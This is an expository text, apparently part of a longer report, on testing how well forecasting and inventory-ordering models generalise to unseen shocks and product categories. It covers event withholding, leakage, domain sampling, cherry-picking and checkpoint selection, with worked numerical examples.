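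Removing all storms above Category 2 from the training data tests whether a weather model can forecast shocks more severe than any it has seen. The model trained this way could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Removing these storms from only one ocean tests whether the model can forecast a familiar kind of shock in a new domain, and this version showed some promise in applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well overall, so an ordinary test score would not have shown the difference.

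Newer weather models do much better on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a model called FGN beat a leading conventional forecasting system on track forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the study used existing models without removing strong storms from their training data, so it mainly tests new occurrences and doesn't overturn the finding about severity.

The cyclone results suggest that training a policy on strikes in the retailer's supermarkets could help prepare it for strikes in the garden centres, but training on short strikes may not prepare it for a long one. The analogy is loose because air obeys the same physics over every ocean, while shoppers behave less consistently.

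### Where an event begins and ends

Suppose dockers strike from 10 to 24 March. Their union announces the plan on 1 March, and some customers start buying early. The queue of ships doesn't clear until 30 April. In the retailer's data, the event therefore runs from 1 March to 30 April.

Leaving out those two months is still not enough, because a training example covers more than the day of the decision. Suppose the policy's inputs go back $H$ days and the outcome that scores its decision extends $h$ days forward. An example for a decision on day $t$ then uses data from $t-H$ to $t+h$. If the event lasts from day $s$ to day $e$, the evaluator has to leave out every decision with

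$$s - h \le t \le e + H.$$

Each decision uses sixteen weeks of history and has outcomes that extend three weeks ahead, so withholding a 15-day strike excludes decisions from 8 February to 20 August and removes 194 days of training data.

Many retailers use sales in the same week of the previous year to predict seasonal demand, so sales from the strike would reappear in the inputs the following March. Annual averages and the constants used to rescale inputs can also include data from the strike. The evaluator should recompute these averages and constants without that data, and either drop the affected weeks of the following year or mask the previous year's sales in those weeks.

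Evaluators should fix the event's start and end dates by a rule before anyone sees the policy's scores. Otherwise, they may be tempted to exclude a week when the policy did badly by attributing it to some other problem. For example, the event could start with the first public report and end once delivery times have been normal for four weeks in a row. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) takes a similar approach in testing StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a rainstorm from its first six hours. The study withholds Hurricane Harvey from training as an extreme event. The researchers fixed the severity ranking and the exclusion rule before generating any storms, so tuning to the withheld storms can't explain the results.

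Some shock events have no clear end. Many people who began buying groceries online during the COVID-19 pandemic never returned to their old shopping habits, so no later month is free of its effects. The only way to fully withhold the pandemic is to train on data from before it began.

The test period also needs a defined start and end, and where they fall can change which policy performs better. Suppose demand for toilet paper is normally 10 packs a week. Panic buying raises it to 30 for two weeks, then it falls to 5 for four weeks while customers use up what they bought. A steady policy starts every week with 15 packs. A chasing policy orders enough to bring its stock up to twice the previous week's demand. Orders arrive before the next week starts, each leftover pack costs 1 per week, and each pack of unmet demand costs 10.

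| Weeks | Weekly demand | Cost of the steady policy | Cost of the chasing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30 | 300 | 130 |
| 3–6 | 5 | 40 | 190 |
| 7–8 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | | 350 | 370 |

The chasing policy costs less than half as much during the two weeks of panic buying, but slightly more over all eight weeks, because it ends the panic with a large surplus of toilet paper. The replay should therefore run until stock has returned to its usual level. It should also start well before the shock, so that each policy enters it with the stock it would have held.

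### Leakage through shared dates

Withholding a product does not withhold a shock that also hit the products used for training. Suppose a strike hits cream, yoghurt, cheese and butter in the same weeks, and the evaluator withholds every cream record but trains on the other three products for the same year. If the date is among the policy's inputs, the policy can learn from the yoghurt records to stock up in early March, and it will then do very well on cream. Even without a date, the weeks before the strike may have a recognisable pattern, such as a particular run of early buying and late lorries.

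Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call this indirect leakage. They are concerned with large forecasting models that train on many thousands of series and then forecast series they have never seen. (They also found that models often train on datasets that others use as tests, which a later section covers.)

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) forecast Madrid metro ridership in 2024 with two models trained only on bus, road and train traffic. One model's training series all stopped before the metro test period began, while the other's continued to the end of it. The second model's average error was 43% lower (248.24 against 439.14), although neither had trained on any metro data.

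Madrid is close to the worst case, since nearly all the training series rise and fall with the metro. The model with the overlap also had more training data, which might have helped by itself. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues therefore designed a harder test around the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small forecasting network from scratch on 484 series. Only seven were stock indices, such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei 225, and the rest were unrelated to finance. The first version's stock data ended in December 2019 and the second's in December 2020. The second's also started a year later, so both had almost exactly the same amount. Both versions then forecast the 2020 values of the S&P 500, an American index that neither had trained on.

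| Stock data in training | Average error to 1 May | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| End in December 2019 | 216.9 | 108.3 |
| Run through December 2020 | 190.2 | 108.7 |

Up to 1 May, the version trained with the overlap had the lower error in eight of ten training runs, by as much as 37%. The difference between the averages is about three standard errors. The advantage disappeared after that date, which suggests that the network had learned the crash rather than improved at forecasting in general. The overlapping data made up less than 1% of the training observations.

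Two details of the design make it harder to attribute the gain to the shared shock alone. One of the seven training indices was the Dow Jones, which is closely related to the withheld series because its 30 large American companies are nearly all in the S&P 500 as well. The researchers also tuned the overlapping version on stock data from the second half of 2020, so its settings, as well as its training, could have reflected information about that year. Repeating the experiment without the Dow Jones would show how much training on a shared crash helps when the companies are different.

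Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues expect larger models to exploit this kind of leakage more, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows its size in the models people use. They also warn that withheld data can re-enter training at another frequency. If the retailer withholds daily sales of cream during the strike but trains on weekly dairy totals, the strike is still in the training data.

Leaked information about when a shock will happen probably helps an ordering policy even more than a forecaster. Expecting a strike reduces a forecaster's error during the strike, but it lets an ordering policy fill the warehouse beforehand and avoid most of the shortage.

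### A common cut-off date

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues propose a single cut-off date for all series and all models. If the latest training observation used by any of the compared models is from day $t$, every test observation must come from day $t+1$ or later. The evaluator no longer has to work out which series are related, because no training series extends into the test period.

The strictest way to apply the rule is to test on events that haven't happened yet. *TS-Arena Technical Report* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform where forecasters register their predictions before the outcomes exist. Past rounds go into a *Backtesting Archive*, which researchers can use to test a new model offline, provided the model's training data end before the evaluation period starts.

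Live testing after the training cut-off works well for ordinary weeks, but testing on rare events this way could take a very long time. If port strikes occur at random about once every ten years, a year of live testing has only a 10% chance of including one. Even over ten years, there is a 37% chance of no strike. Each time the retailer retrains on recent data, the cut-off moves forward and the test period starts over.

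A retailer that trains its own policy can instead set the clock back, for instance by training on data up to the end of 2019 and testing on 2020. It then has a shock to test on straight away, but loses all the later training data, and the policy it tests isn't the one it will deploy. The designers also know what happened in 2020. If they add an input for panic buying because they remember the empty shelves, information about the test has reached the policy through them. (Setting the clock back is harder still with a language model that has read about the pandemic, a problem for a later section.)

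Removing the event and training on the periods before and after it keeps more data. This seems reasonable for a short local disruption with a clear end, such as the 15-day strike, as long as the evaluator removes all 194 days for every product. For a pandemic, it is safer to train only on data from before it began.

### Simulated demand shocks

Barati and Hu model shocks in their simulated inventory benchmark as abrupt steps in average demand. One of their policies, DAgger-B, learned to imitate an expert's decisions. It earned 94.6% of the oracle's profit when demand was steady, but an average of only 33% when demand changed over time.

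The 33% is an average over ten scenarios, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shocks. Only four of the scenarios contain a shock, always combined with a trend and seasonal swings. Four others have the trend and seasonal swings without a shock, and the last two replay a recorded month of Walmart sales. Barati and Hu report that DAgger-B performed well on the Walmart sales. If it earned 90% there, it averaged about 19% on the other eight scenarios, but that still doesn't separate the effect of the shocks from that of the trends.

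The benchmark pairs every scenario that has a shock with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so subtracting one score from the other would isolate the shock's effect.

Training differences also complicate comparisons between policies:

| Policy | Steady demand | Changing demand |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger-B (imitation) | 95% | 33% |
| Residual (a textbook rule with learned corrections) | 87% | 68% |
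| PPO-Transformer (reinforcement learning) | 74% | 77% |

The table is weak evidence that reinforcement learning handles shocks left out of training better than imitation does. PPO-Transformer looks by far the most robust, but Barati and Hu trained both it and the Residual policy on demand patterns that changed at random from one episode to the next. Those patterns may well have included shocks, in which case PPO-Transformer's 77% score measures performance on new shocks of a kind already used in training. Both policies also received information about the current demand pattern that DAgger-B had to infer from past sales.

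A more recent study, *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and Baisa, 2026), has a similar limit. It simulates a product that alternates between a quiet regime, with average demand of 5 units a day, and a busy one, with 25. Each regime has a 97% chance of continuing from one day to the next, so it lasts about 33 days on average. The policies don't receive the current regime as an input. The study compares a network with a memory of the whole episode, a network that receives only the last five days of demand, and a tuned reorder rule. When orders took ten days to arrive, their average rewards were 329, 151 and −201, respectively. When orders arrived at once, the two networks performed about equally.

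The 30 test episodes use the same two regimes as training, with the same chance of switching, so they test new sequences of known regimes. They test new occurrences very thoroughly, since each episode lasts 5,000 days and contains about 150 switches. But each network had already trained on 5 million days, with about 150,000 switches between the same two levels of demand, and no retailer has experienced that many port strikes. Haines and Baisa acknowledge that they studied only part of a larger family of demand patterns, and that adding regimes or changing how often they switch would probably alter the gap between the networks.

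The simulator limits orders to 40 units a day, so if demand in a new regime averaged 60, every policy would run out of stock and the score would mostly reflect the limit. An average of 35 would still be more severe than anything in training, but a good policy could meet it. The simulator also caps the networks' inputs, so the evaluator would need to check that the networks can distinguish an average of 35 from one of 25.

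### Withholding COVID-19 by keyword

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, withheld a real event by its content instead of its dates. They built a dataset of 4.2 million news articles from 2017 to 2022 and trained a classifier to predict whether an article came from a reliable publisher. In one split, they put every article containing a keyword related to COVID-19 in the test set and trained the classifier on the rest. Other splits withheld topics, publishers or political leanings. They scored the classifier from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

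| Withheld | Score on familiar articles | Score on withheld articles |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 articles | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The classifier did no worse on pandemic news than on other news. It was built on a language model whose news training data ended in February 2019, so that data didn't cover the pandemic either.

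The keyword filter didn't remove every article from the pandemic period, so a story from April 2020 about empty offices or falling oil prices could stay in the training set if it didn't mention the virus. More importantly, the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets, and each article takes its publisher's label. Verhoeven and colleagues masked names and links that would identify a publisher, but writing style is harder to hide. They suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic in much the same way as earlier events.

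The pandemic caused mostly covariate shift in news articles, adding new words but leaving the relation between style and reliability largely intact. In shops it caused concept shift, because it changed how customers responded to prices, weekdays and empty shelves. A classifier's success with pandemic news is therefore little reason to expect an ordering policy to succeed.

### Why one pandemic is one observation

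The pandemic reached all 3,000 of the retailer's products, which makes it look like 3,000 tests. To see why it isn't, write the saving on product $i$ in shock $k$, compared with the baseline, as

$$d_{ik} = \mu + s_k + p_{ik}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average saving over all shocks of this kind, which is what the retailer wants to know. The term $s_k$ is how far shock $k$ departs from that average for every product at once, and $p_{ik}$ is the product's own departure. If $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of those two terms, the average over $K$ independent shocks with $N$ products in each has a standard error of

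$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{KN}}.$$

More products shrink only the second part. Suppose $\sigma_s$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma_p$ is 20:

| Shocks | Products in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 5.1 points |

Adding three more shocks halves the error, whereas using thirty times as many products barely reduces it. With a single shock, the evaluator also cannot estimate $\sigma_s$. A standard error calculated from the spread among the 3,000 products would be $20/\sqrt{3000}$, or about 0.4 points, which is far too small.

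Repeating the training or the evaluation doesn't add shocks. The ten training runs in the S&P 500 experiment show how much the result depends on the network's random starting weights, but they all forecast the same crash. In Barati and Hu's benchmark, both Walmart scenarios replay the same 30 days of sales, however many times the evaluator runs them. Later waves of a pandemic add some evidence, but less than separate pandemics would, because customers and suppliers have learned from the first wave.

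An evaluator with one recorded shock can still describe what happened to each product during it and compare groups among the 3,000 products, such as fresh and frozen food. These results support conclusions only about that shock.

### Simulated and recorded shocks

Simulation is attractive because so few shocks have been recorded. An evaluator can generate a thousand strikes, vary their length while holding everything else fixed, and test every policy on the same ones. Simulation is also the only practical way to estimate how results vary from one shock to the next.

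The weakness is that every simulated shock comes from its author's list. Barati and Hu's shocks change demand, while delivery times stay fixed, and they name supply disruptions and variable delivery times as work for the future. During a real pandemic, demand jumped while suppliers closed and staff fell ill. A policy could pass a thousand simulated demand steps without ever facing late deliveries. If the same generator also supplies the training shocks, the test covers only new occurrences, even if each one has a different date and size.

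Recorded shocks include combinations that nobody thought to list. For example, in the Favorita test by Maggiar and colleagues, an earthquake caused a spike in demand during the test period, and one learned policy responded with a loop of ever-larger purchases. A second policy, trained with a penalty for breaking known ordering rules, did not enter such a loop.

Maggiar and colleagues found in simulation that steady demand keeps stock within a narrow range, so a policy gets little training outside it. Without the penalty, a policy at unfamiliar stock levels can order more because it already has more, so that each delivery leads to a larger order. In the steady simulations, adding the penalty changed the average reward by less than 0.3%, so a test without a shock would have shown little difference between policies trained with and without the penalty.

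One earthquake can't show how often the loop would occur. But once a recorded shock has exposed the failure, the evaluator can simulate hundreds of similar spikes, of different sizes and on different products, and count how many trigger the loop.

The simulator needs its own test. The evaluator can withhold recorded shocks from whoever builds it, much as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* does with severe storms. If a simulator built from the retailer's short strikes can't produce anything like the six-week strike in the records, a policy's success on its simulated strikes is weak evidence that the policy would handle long ones.

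## Which domains to withhold, and how many

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that its policy will cut costs in any product category it might enter next. A wholesaler offers to share its sales records for 40 categories that the retailer doesn't sell yet, from pet food to power tools. If these are the categories the retailer might enter, the list is the target population, and the evaluator can draw the test domains from it. An analyst needs about a week to prepare the records for one category, so testing all 40 would take most of a year.

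Listing the domains to withhold before testing shows which conclusions the test can't support. If the list omits hospital supplies, a score on pet food and power tools is little evidence of how the policy would perform on hospital supplies. The list can also shrink once the evaluator removes everything the policy has already trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the training data of 22 large forecasting models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets were new to all the models.

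### Four ways to choose

Suppose 24 of the 40 categories are close to the retailer's current range, and the policy would save 12% there on average. It would save 6% in 12 moderately different categories and raise costs by 10% in the last four, which are very different. The average saving over the whole list is then (24 × 12 + 12 × 6 − 4 × 10)/40 = 8%. The evaluator doesn't know these figures, and the result depends on how the evaluator chooses the test categories:

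| Choice | Saving it tends to find | What that saving describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | All 40 categories |
| Stratified, then weighted | 8% | All 40 categories, and each group separately |
| Convenience (the categories with the cleanest records, all close to the current range) | 12% | The categories tested |
| Deliberately distant | −10% | The four very different categories |

Choosing at random gives every category the same chance of selection. One draw may give a result above or below 8%, but the errors cancel out over many draws. A random draw of 12 categories still has a 22% chance of missing all four of the very different ones.

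A stratified choice avoids this by dividing the list into groups and drawing, say, four categories from each. The very different categories then make up a third of the test but only a tenth of the list. The evaluator must therefore weight each group's average by the group's share of the list, which gives 8% again. The unweighted average of the three groups would be 2.7%.

When researchers choose categories for convenience, weighting cannot correct the result, because nobody knows what chance the other categories had of being selected. Such choices are common because researchers often have no list of categories to sample from. *AutoSaddler* (2026), a method for improving the software that surrounds a language-model agent, uses whatever grouping each benchmark offers. One benchmark is grouped by simulated world, each with its own persona, and another by code repository. A third has 89 tasks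 with no natural grouping, so the researchers split it at random. Withholding whole repositories is a harder test than withholding random tasks, but the benchmark includes only the repositories its designers happened to choose, so the score has no known margin of error for repositories in general.

*BenchMake* (2025) is a tool that deliberately selects the edge cases of a scientific dataset as the test set. Its developers expect models to score worse on these cases than on an ordinary split. Testing on edge cases is a good way to look for weaknesses, but the score doesn't estimate average performance.

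### Should test cases be far from the training data?

Researchers who map forests and soils disagree about whether to test models on distant locations. They train a model on a few hundred surveyed plots, then use it to predict a quantity such as vegetation mass everywhere else. Nearby plots tend to be alike, so some researchers recommend spatial cross-validation, which tests the model only on plots far from those it trained on. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that this doesn't properly measure how accurate the map is.

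One study took an existing vegetation map of part of the Amazon basin, measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres, and treated it as the truth. This made it possible to calculate a model's real error over the whole area and compare it with several estimates of it. The study trained each model on 500 one-kilometre squares and repeated the experiment 500 times for each of three layouts of training squares.

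| How the error was estimated | Training squares spread out | Training squares in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random sample of 500 squares | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random splits of the training squares | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Withholding whole blocks | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Testing one square at a time, with no training squares within 350 km | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

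The spatial methods were too pessimistic because they scored only places far from any training square, although much of the map is close to one. A separate random sample includes near and far places in the same proportions as the map. Wadoux and colleagues call this a probability sample, meaning that every place has a known, positive chance of selection. It gives an unbiased estimate even if some test squares are next to training squares, because the test squares are chosen at random.

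The case for spatial separation is strongest when surveyed plots are clustered and most of the map is far from any of them, because a random split then mainly tests the model near existing plots. Ploton and colleagues (2020), whose work Wadoux and colleagues criticise, mapped forests in central Africa and found that their model had almost no predictive power once they separated test plots from training plots. Wadoux and colleagues agree that random splits are too optimistic for clustered data, but expect spatial separation to overcorrect.

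A new probability sample would avoid the problem, but someone has to go into the forest to collect it. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report a consensus that such a sample is ideal, but no agreement on what to do without one.

The two sides are also making partly different claims. Wadoux and colleagues want to estimate the accuracy of one map, including the parts near surveyed plots. Someone who plans to use the model in another rainforest needs to know how well it predicts far from any surveyed plot, and spatial separation comes closer to testing that.

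The evaluator is right to withhold whole categories, because the retailer has no training records for any category it might enter. But if the retailer might sell pet food, the evaluator shouldn't exclude it from the test for being too similar to groceries. Doing so would make the estimate too pessimistic, as happened with the maps.

### How many domains

The formula used earlier for shocks also applies to domains. Suppose the evaluator draws $K$ categories at random and tests the policy on $n$ products in each. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the categories' true average savings, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of savings among products in the same category.

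Averaging $n$ products shrinks the variance between products to $\sigma_w^2/n$, but leaves $\sigma_b^2$ as it was, because all $n$ products belong to one category. One category's average therefore has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n$. Averaging $K$ independent categories divides this by $K$:

$$\text{variance of the overall average} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 15 percentage points and $\sigma_w$ is 40:

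| Categories | Products in each | Products in total | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 7.8 points | ±21.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.8 points | ±19.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 5.2 points | ±10.9 |

Increasing a test from 100 products to 1,000 in the same five categories reduces the standard error by only one point, while spreading the original 100 products over 20 categories reduces it by 2.6 points.

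More categories usually cost more, though. If preparing a category costs $c_d$ and testing one product costs $c_p$, the best number of products per category is

$$n = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_d}{c_p}}.$$

If preparing a category costs as much as testing 20 products, the best number of products per category is about 12, though the exact number matters little. With a budget equal to the cost of testing 400 products, 10 categories of 20 products would give a standard error of 5.5 points, and 5 categories of 60 would give 7.1.

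The formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. If the claim covers only the 40 listed categories and the evaluator tests 20 of them, only half the list remains untested, so the first term is multiplied by $1 - 20/40$. The standard error then falls from 5.2 to 4.7 points.

It also assumes that the categories are independent. An analyst could divide pet food into cat food, dog food and birdseed and count three domains instead of one, but this would barely change the number of independent tests, because a policy that does badly on cat food will probably do badly on dog food too.

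Domains also differ in size. In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out a task's rule from a few examples. After filtering, they had 123,845 questions from 44 tasks. The largest tasks would have dominated a random sample, so the team capped the number of questions from each group, using the lowest cap that still gave the total they wanted. If three groups hold 1,000, 300 and 40 questions and the target is 500, the cap is 230, and the test takes 230, 230 and 40.

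Capping the number of cases from each domain moves the result from an average over cases toward an average over domains. A retailer might prefer to weight each category by its expected sales, since a 10% saving on pet food could be worth more than a 30% saving on birdcages.

### Wide intervals and the worst domain

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know $\sigma_b$ or $\sigma_w$ and has to estimate the standard error from the category averages. Suppose the policy saves 24%, 18%, 15% and 9% in four categories and raises costs by 16% in a fifth. The average saving is 10%. The standard deviation of the five results is 15.5 points, so the standard error is $15.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 6.9 points.

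With a large sample, the evaluator would multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. But five results can be close together by luck, which makes the estimated standard error too small. The t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier when there are fewer domains: 2.09 for twenty domains, 2.78 for five, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. With five categories, the interval runs from −9% to 29%, so the test hasn't shown that the policy saves money on average across the list. Two withheld domains give almost no information about the average over a wider population unless their results are nearly identical.

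Even the wider interval depends on the category averages having a roughly bell-shaped distribution. They may not have one, because costs can rise without limit and a few categories may go very badly. A random draw of five would miss all four of the very different categories 57% of the time, and the retailer could not then detect them from the interval.

The evaluator should publish the result for every domain and point out the worst. According to Yu and colleagues, image benchmarks that withhold domains mostly use the average result, while those concerned with underrepresented groups mostly use the result for the worst group. A retailer can use both, because the average matters most if it plans to enter many categories and the worst result matters more if its business will depend on one.

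The worst result depends on how many domains the evaluator tests. If true savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the worst of five categories will be about 17 points below the average, and the worst of twenty about 28 points below. So a policy tested on twenty categories can look riskier than an identical one tested on five.

The number of products per category also matters. With five products per category, chance differences between products are enough to give each category's average a standard error of 18 points, so the category that appears worst may do so only because of which products were sampled. Twenty categories of five products are therefore a good design for estimating the overall average, but they don't reliably show where the policy fails. With 20 products in each category, the standard error falls to 9 points for each category's average and to 3.9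 for the overall average.

### Choosing test sets after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the results didn't influence the choice of domains. Suppose a policy saves nothing on average, but its savings vary between categories with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the retailer tests the policy on 13 categories and reports only the best four, their average saving will typically be about 16%.

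In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets could change a ranking. They compared 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on 13 widely used datasets. For each method, they looked for the selection of datasets that gave it the best rank.

With three datasets, 54% of the thirteen methods could come first, and 92% could reach the top three. With four datasets, the figures were 46% and 77%. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. The papers Roque and colleagues reviewed typically used three to six datasets.

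Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and it could come first on a selection of up to five datasets. ETS, a classical exponential smoothing method, was much steadier. It shared the best median rank with NHITS, a newer neural network, though it came twelfth on one dataset.

These percentages show what a researcher could achieve by choosing datasets to favor a method, not how often researchers do this. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen, and a method counts as a possible winner if it comes first in at least one of these selections. A researcher who picks four without looking at the results is less likely to find the wrong winner, but still could by chance.

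*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately useless method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. This method clearly beat the standard one on twenty carefully picked datasets. The paper adds that outsiders can rarely tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results. The retailer can remove that doubt by publishing its list of categories and the random draw before anyone trains a policy, then reporting the results for every category drawn.

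### Measuring the distance from training

An evaluator who wants distant domains has to check that they really are distant. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of which withheld a whole group of crystals, such as every material that contains magnesium or every material with a certain symmetry. The models then predicted properties of the withheld materials, mainly the energy involved in forming each compound from its elements.

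Most of these tests were easy. When Li and colleagues withheld one chemical element at a time from a large database, a neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. The clearest failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To find out why, they measured how well the training data covered each test material:

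1. Describe every material by a list of numbers, either from the trained network's internal representation or from the inputs of the simpler model.
2. Compress these lists to two dimensions, keeping similar materials close together.
3. Calculate how densely the training materials are packed around each test material.
4. Count the test material as covered if the density is above a fixed threshold.

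| Withheld group | Test materials covered by training |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |

The table's rows come from different databases and models, so small differences between them mean little. But the figures show why withholding a whole row of the periodic table can be an easier test than withholding oxygen alone. Symmetry is also a poor guide to how similar two crystals are, because a slight distortion gives a cubic crystal a different symmetry. A training set without cubic crystals can therefore still contain near copies of them.

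The effect of adding training data also depends on how far the withheld domain is from the training data. Errors on materials with five or more elements kept falling as the training set grew, but increasing the training set from ten thousand materials to a million made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. An evaluator who tested only on materials within the training data's coverage would have concluded that more data always helps.

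Coverage is a limited measure of distance. Li and colleagues found that errors tend to be larger where training data are sparse, but the relation is loose. Coverage also describes only the inputs, so it can't detect concept shift.

A simpler measure is the distance from each test case to its nearest training case. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this measure to check its splits for models that write computer programs. The retailer could describe each product by its average demand, seasonality, delivery time, shelf life and share of days without a sale, all on a common scale. It would then find the training product closest to each power tool.

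Withheld products from the training domains provide a baseline for these distances. If a typical power tool is no farther from its nearest training product than a new shampoo is, testing on power tools is close to an in-domain test, even if they are labeled as a separate domain. The distances also depend on the choice of features, since leaving out shelf life could make cheese seem similar to soap.

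### Varying the distance on purpose

Evaluators who can measure distance can test a policy at several distances to see where it starts to fail. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) does this for language models trained by reinforcement learning. It groups 44,785 problems by the similarity of their text and tests the models on groups at increasing distances from the training problems. Training improved scores on the closest group, but the gains shrank with distance and became losses on the farthest, so a test at only one distance could have suggested either that training helps or that it hurts.

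*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded version of StrategyBench that withholds subtasks, then whole tasks, then whole categories of task. To check that the steps get larger, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict a language model's accuracy on withheld tasks from its accuracy on familiar ones.

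| Withheld | Overlap in required abilities | Variance in accuracy that the forecast explains | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar subtasks | Not given | 91% | 3.1 points |
| 28 subtasks | 0.74 | 68% | 6.2 points |
| 19 tasks | 0.51 | 38% | 9.4 points |
| 7 categories | 0.29 | 15% | 12.8 points |

The overlap is the number of abilities that the training and test tasks share, divided by the number that either requires. As the overlap falls, scores on familiar tasks become a worse guide to scores on unfamiliar ones. The table doesn't show that accuracy also falls, because a task with little overlap can still be easy. For example, before training, Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, scored 29.3% on new questions from familiar subtasks and 53.3% on withheld tasks.

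After training with the paper's own method, the same model gained 35 points on the familiar subtasks but only 10 on the withheld tasks. Its final scores were close, at 64.7% and 63.0%, and on their own would suggest that nearly everything it learned carried over.

In a simulation, the evaluator can set the exact distance between training and test conditions. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to make business decisions such as setting prices and ordering stock. In the pricing problem, twelve parameters determine how demand depends on market conditions and price. Each parameter came from a range one unit wide in training, and the test moved every range upwards by 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

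| Shift | Chance that all twelve parameters lie within their training ranges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues report that performance declined at shifts of 0.5 and 1 but not at 0.1, even though 72% of the test problems at 0.1 had at least one parameter outside its training range. Small departures from the training data therefore hurt performance little, much as new materials caused little trouble when similar ones were in training.

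The network was trained with a variance of 0.2 in the random demand noise, and it lost more revenue when tested at 0.3. The standard pricing algorithms it was compared with also lost more, which suggests that the noisier problem was simply harder.

The retailer can't set how far a real product category is from training, but it can measure that distance for each withheld category and plot the policy's saving against it. It can then use the wholesaler's records to measure the distance of a category it plans to enter, and check how the policy did at similar distances. If the new category is farther from training than every category in the test, the plot gives no direct evidence about it.

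## Model selection, repeated testing and pretraining

Suppose the evaluator withholds pet food and power tools from training. The designers save ten checkpoints during training, test all ten on the withheld categories, and deploy the one with the highest score. Although no records from those categories entered training, the designers used the test results to choose the policy, so its score is no longer evidence about an unseen category.

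### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose all ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true success rate of 67%, and the test has 30 cases. One checkpoint's score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{30}} \approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6 percentage points. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, which is 67 + 1.54 × 8.6, or about 80%. With two checkpoints to choose from, the best score would average 72%, and with fifty it would average 85%.

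Real checkpoints tend to pass and fail together, because they are tested on the same 30 cases and neighbouring checkpoints have learned nearly the same things. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess, so the best of ten would average about 74%.

More test cases also help. With 300 cases instead of 30, even the best of ten independent checkpoints would score only about 71%. But extra cases don't help when the checkpoints really differ. One may order cautiously, which happens to suit both pet food and power tools. It will keep its lead on any number of fresh cases from those two categories, but it may do no better than the others on garden furniture, and only a test on other categories would show this.

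### Three rules for choosing

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings and checkpoints. They compared three such rules on image benchmarks.

| Choose by results on | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | Set aside some records from every training domain, pool them, and pick the setting with the best score | The test domain resembles the training domains |
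| A left-out training domain | Leave out each training domain in turn, pick the setting with the best average on the left-out domains, then retrain on all of them | Training and test domains come from the same source |
| The test domain | Pick the setting with the best score on records from the test domain | The designers will have such records before deployment |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the third rule a valid way to run a benchmark. They included it for comparison and limited it to 20 settings per method, each scored once at the end of training. They chose settings on one part of the test domain's data and calculated the final score on another, so lucky results on the first part couldn't inflate the final score. Any advantage of this rule therefore came from finding settings that suited the domain.

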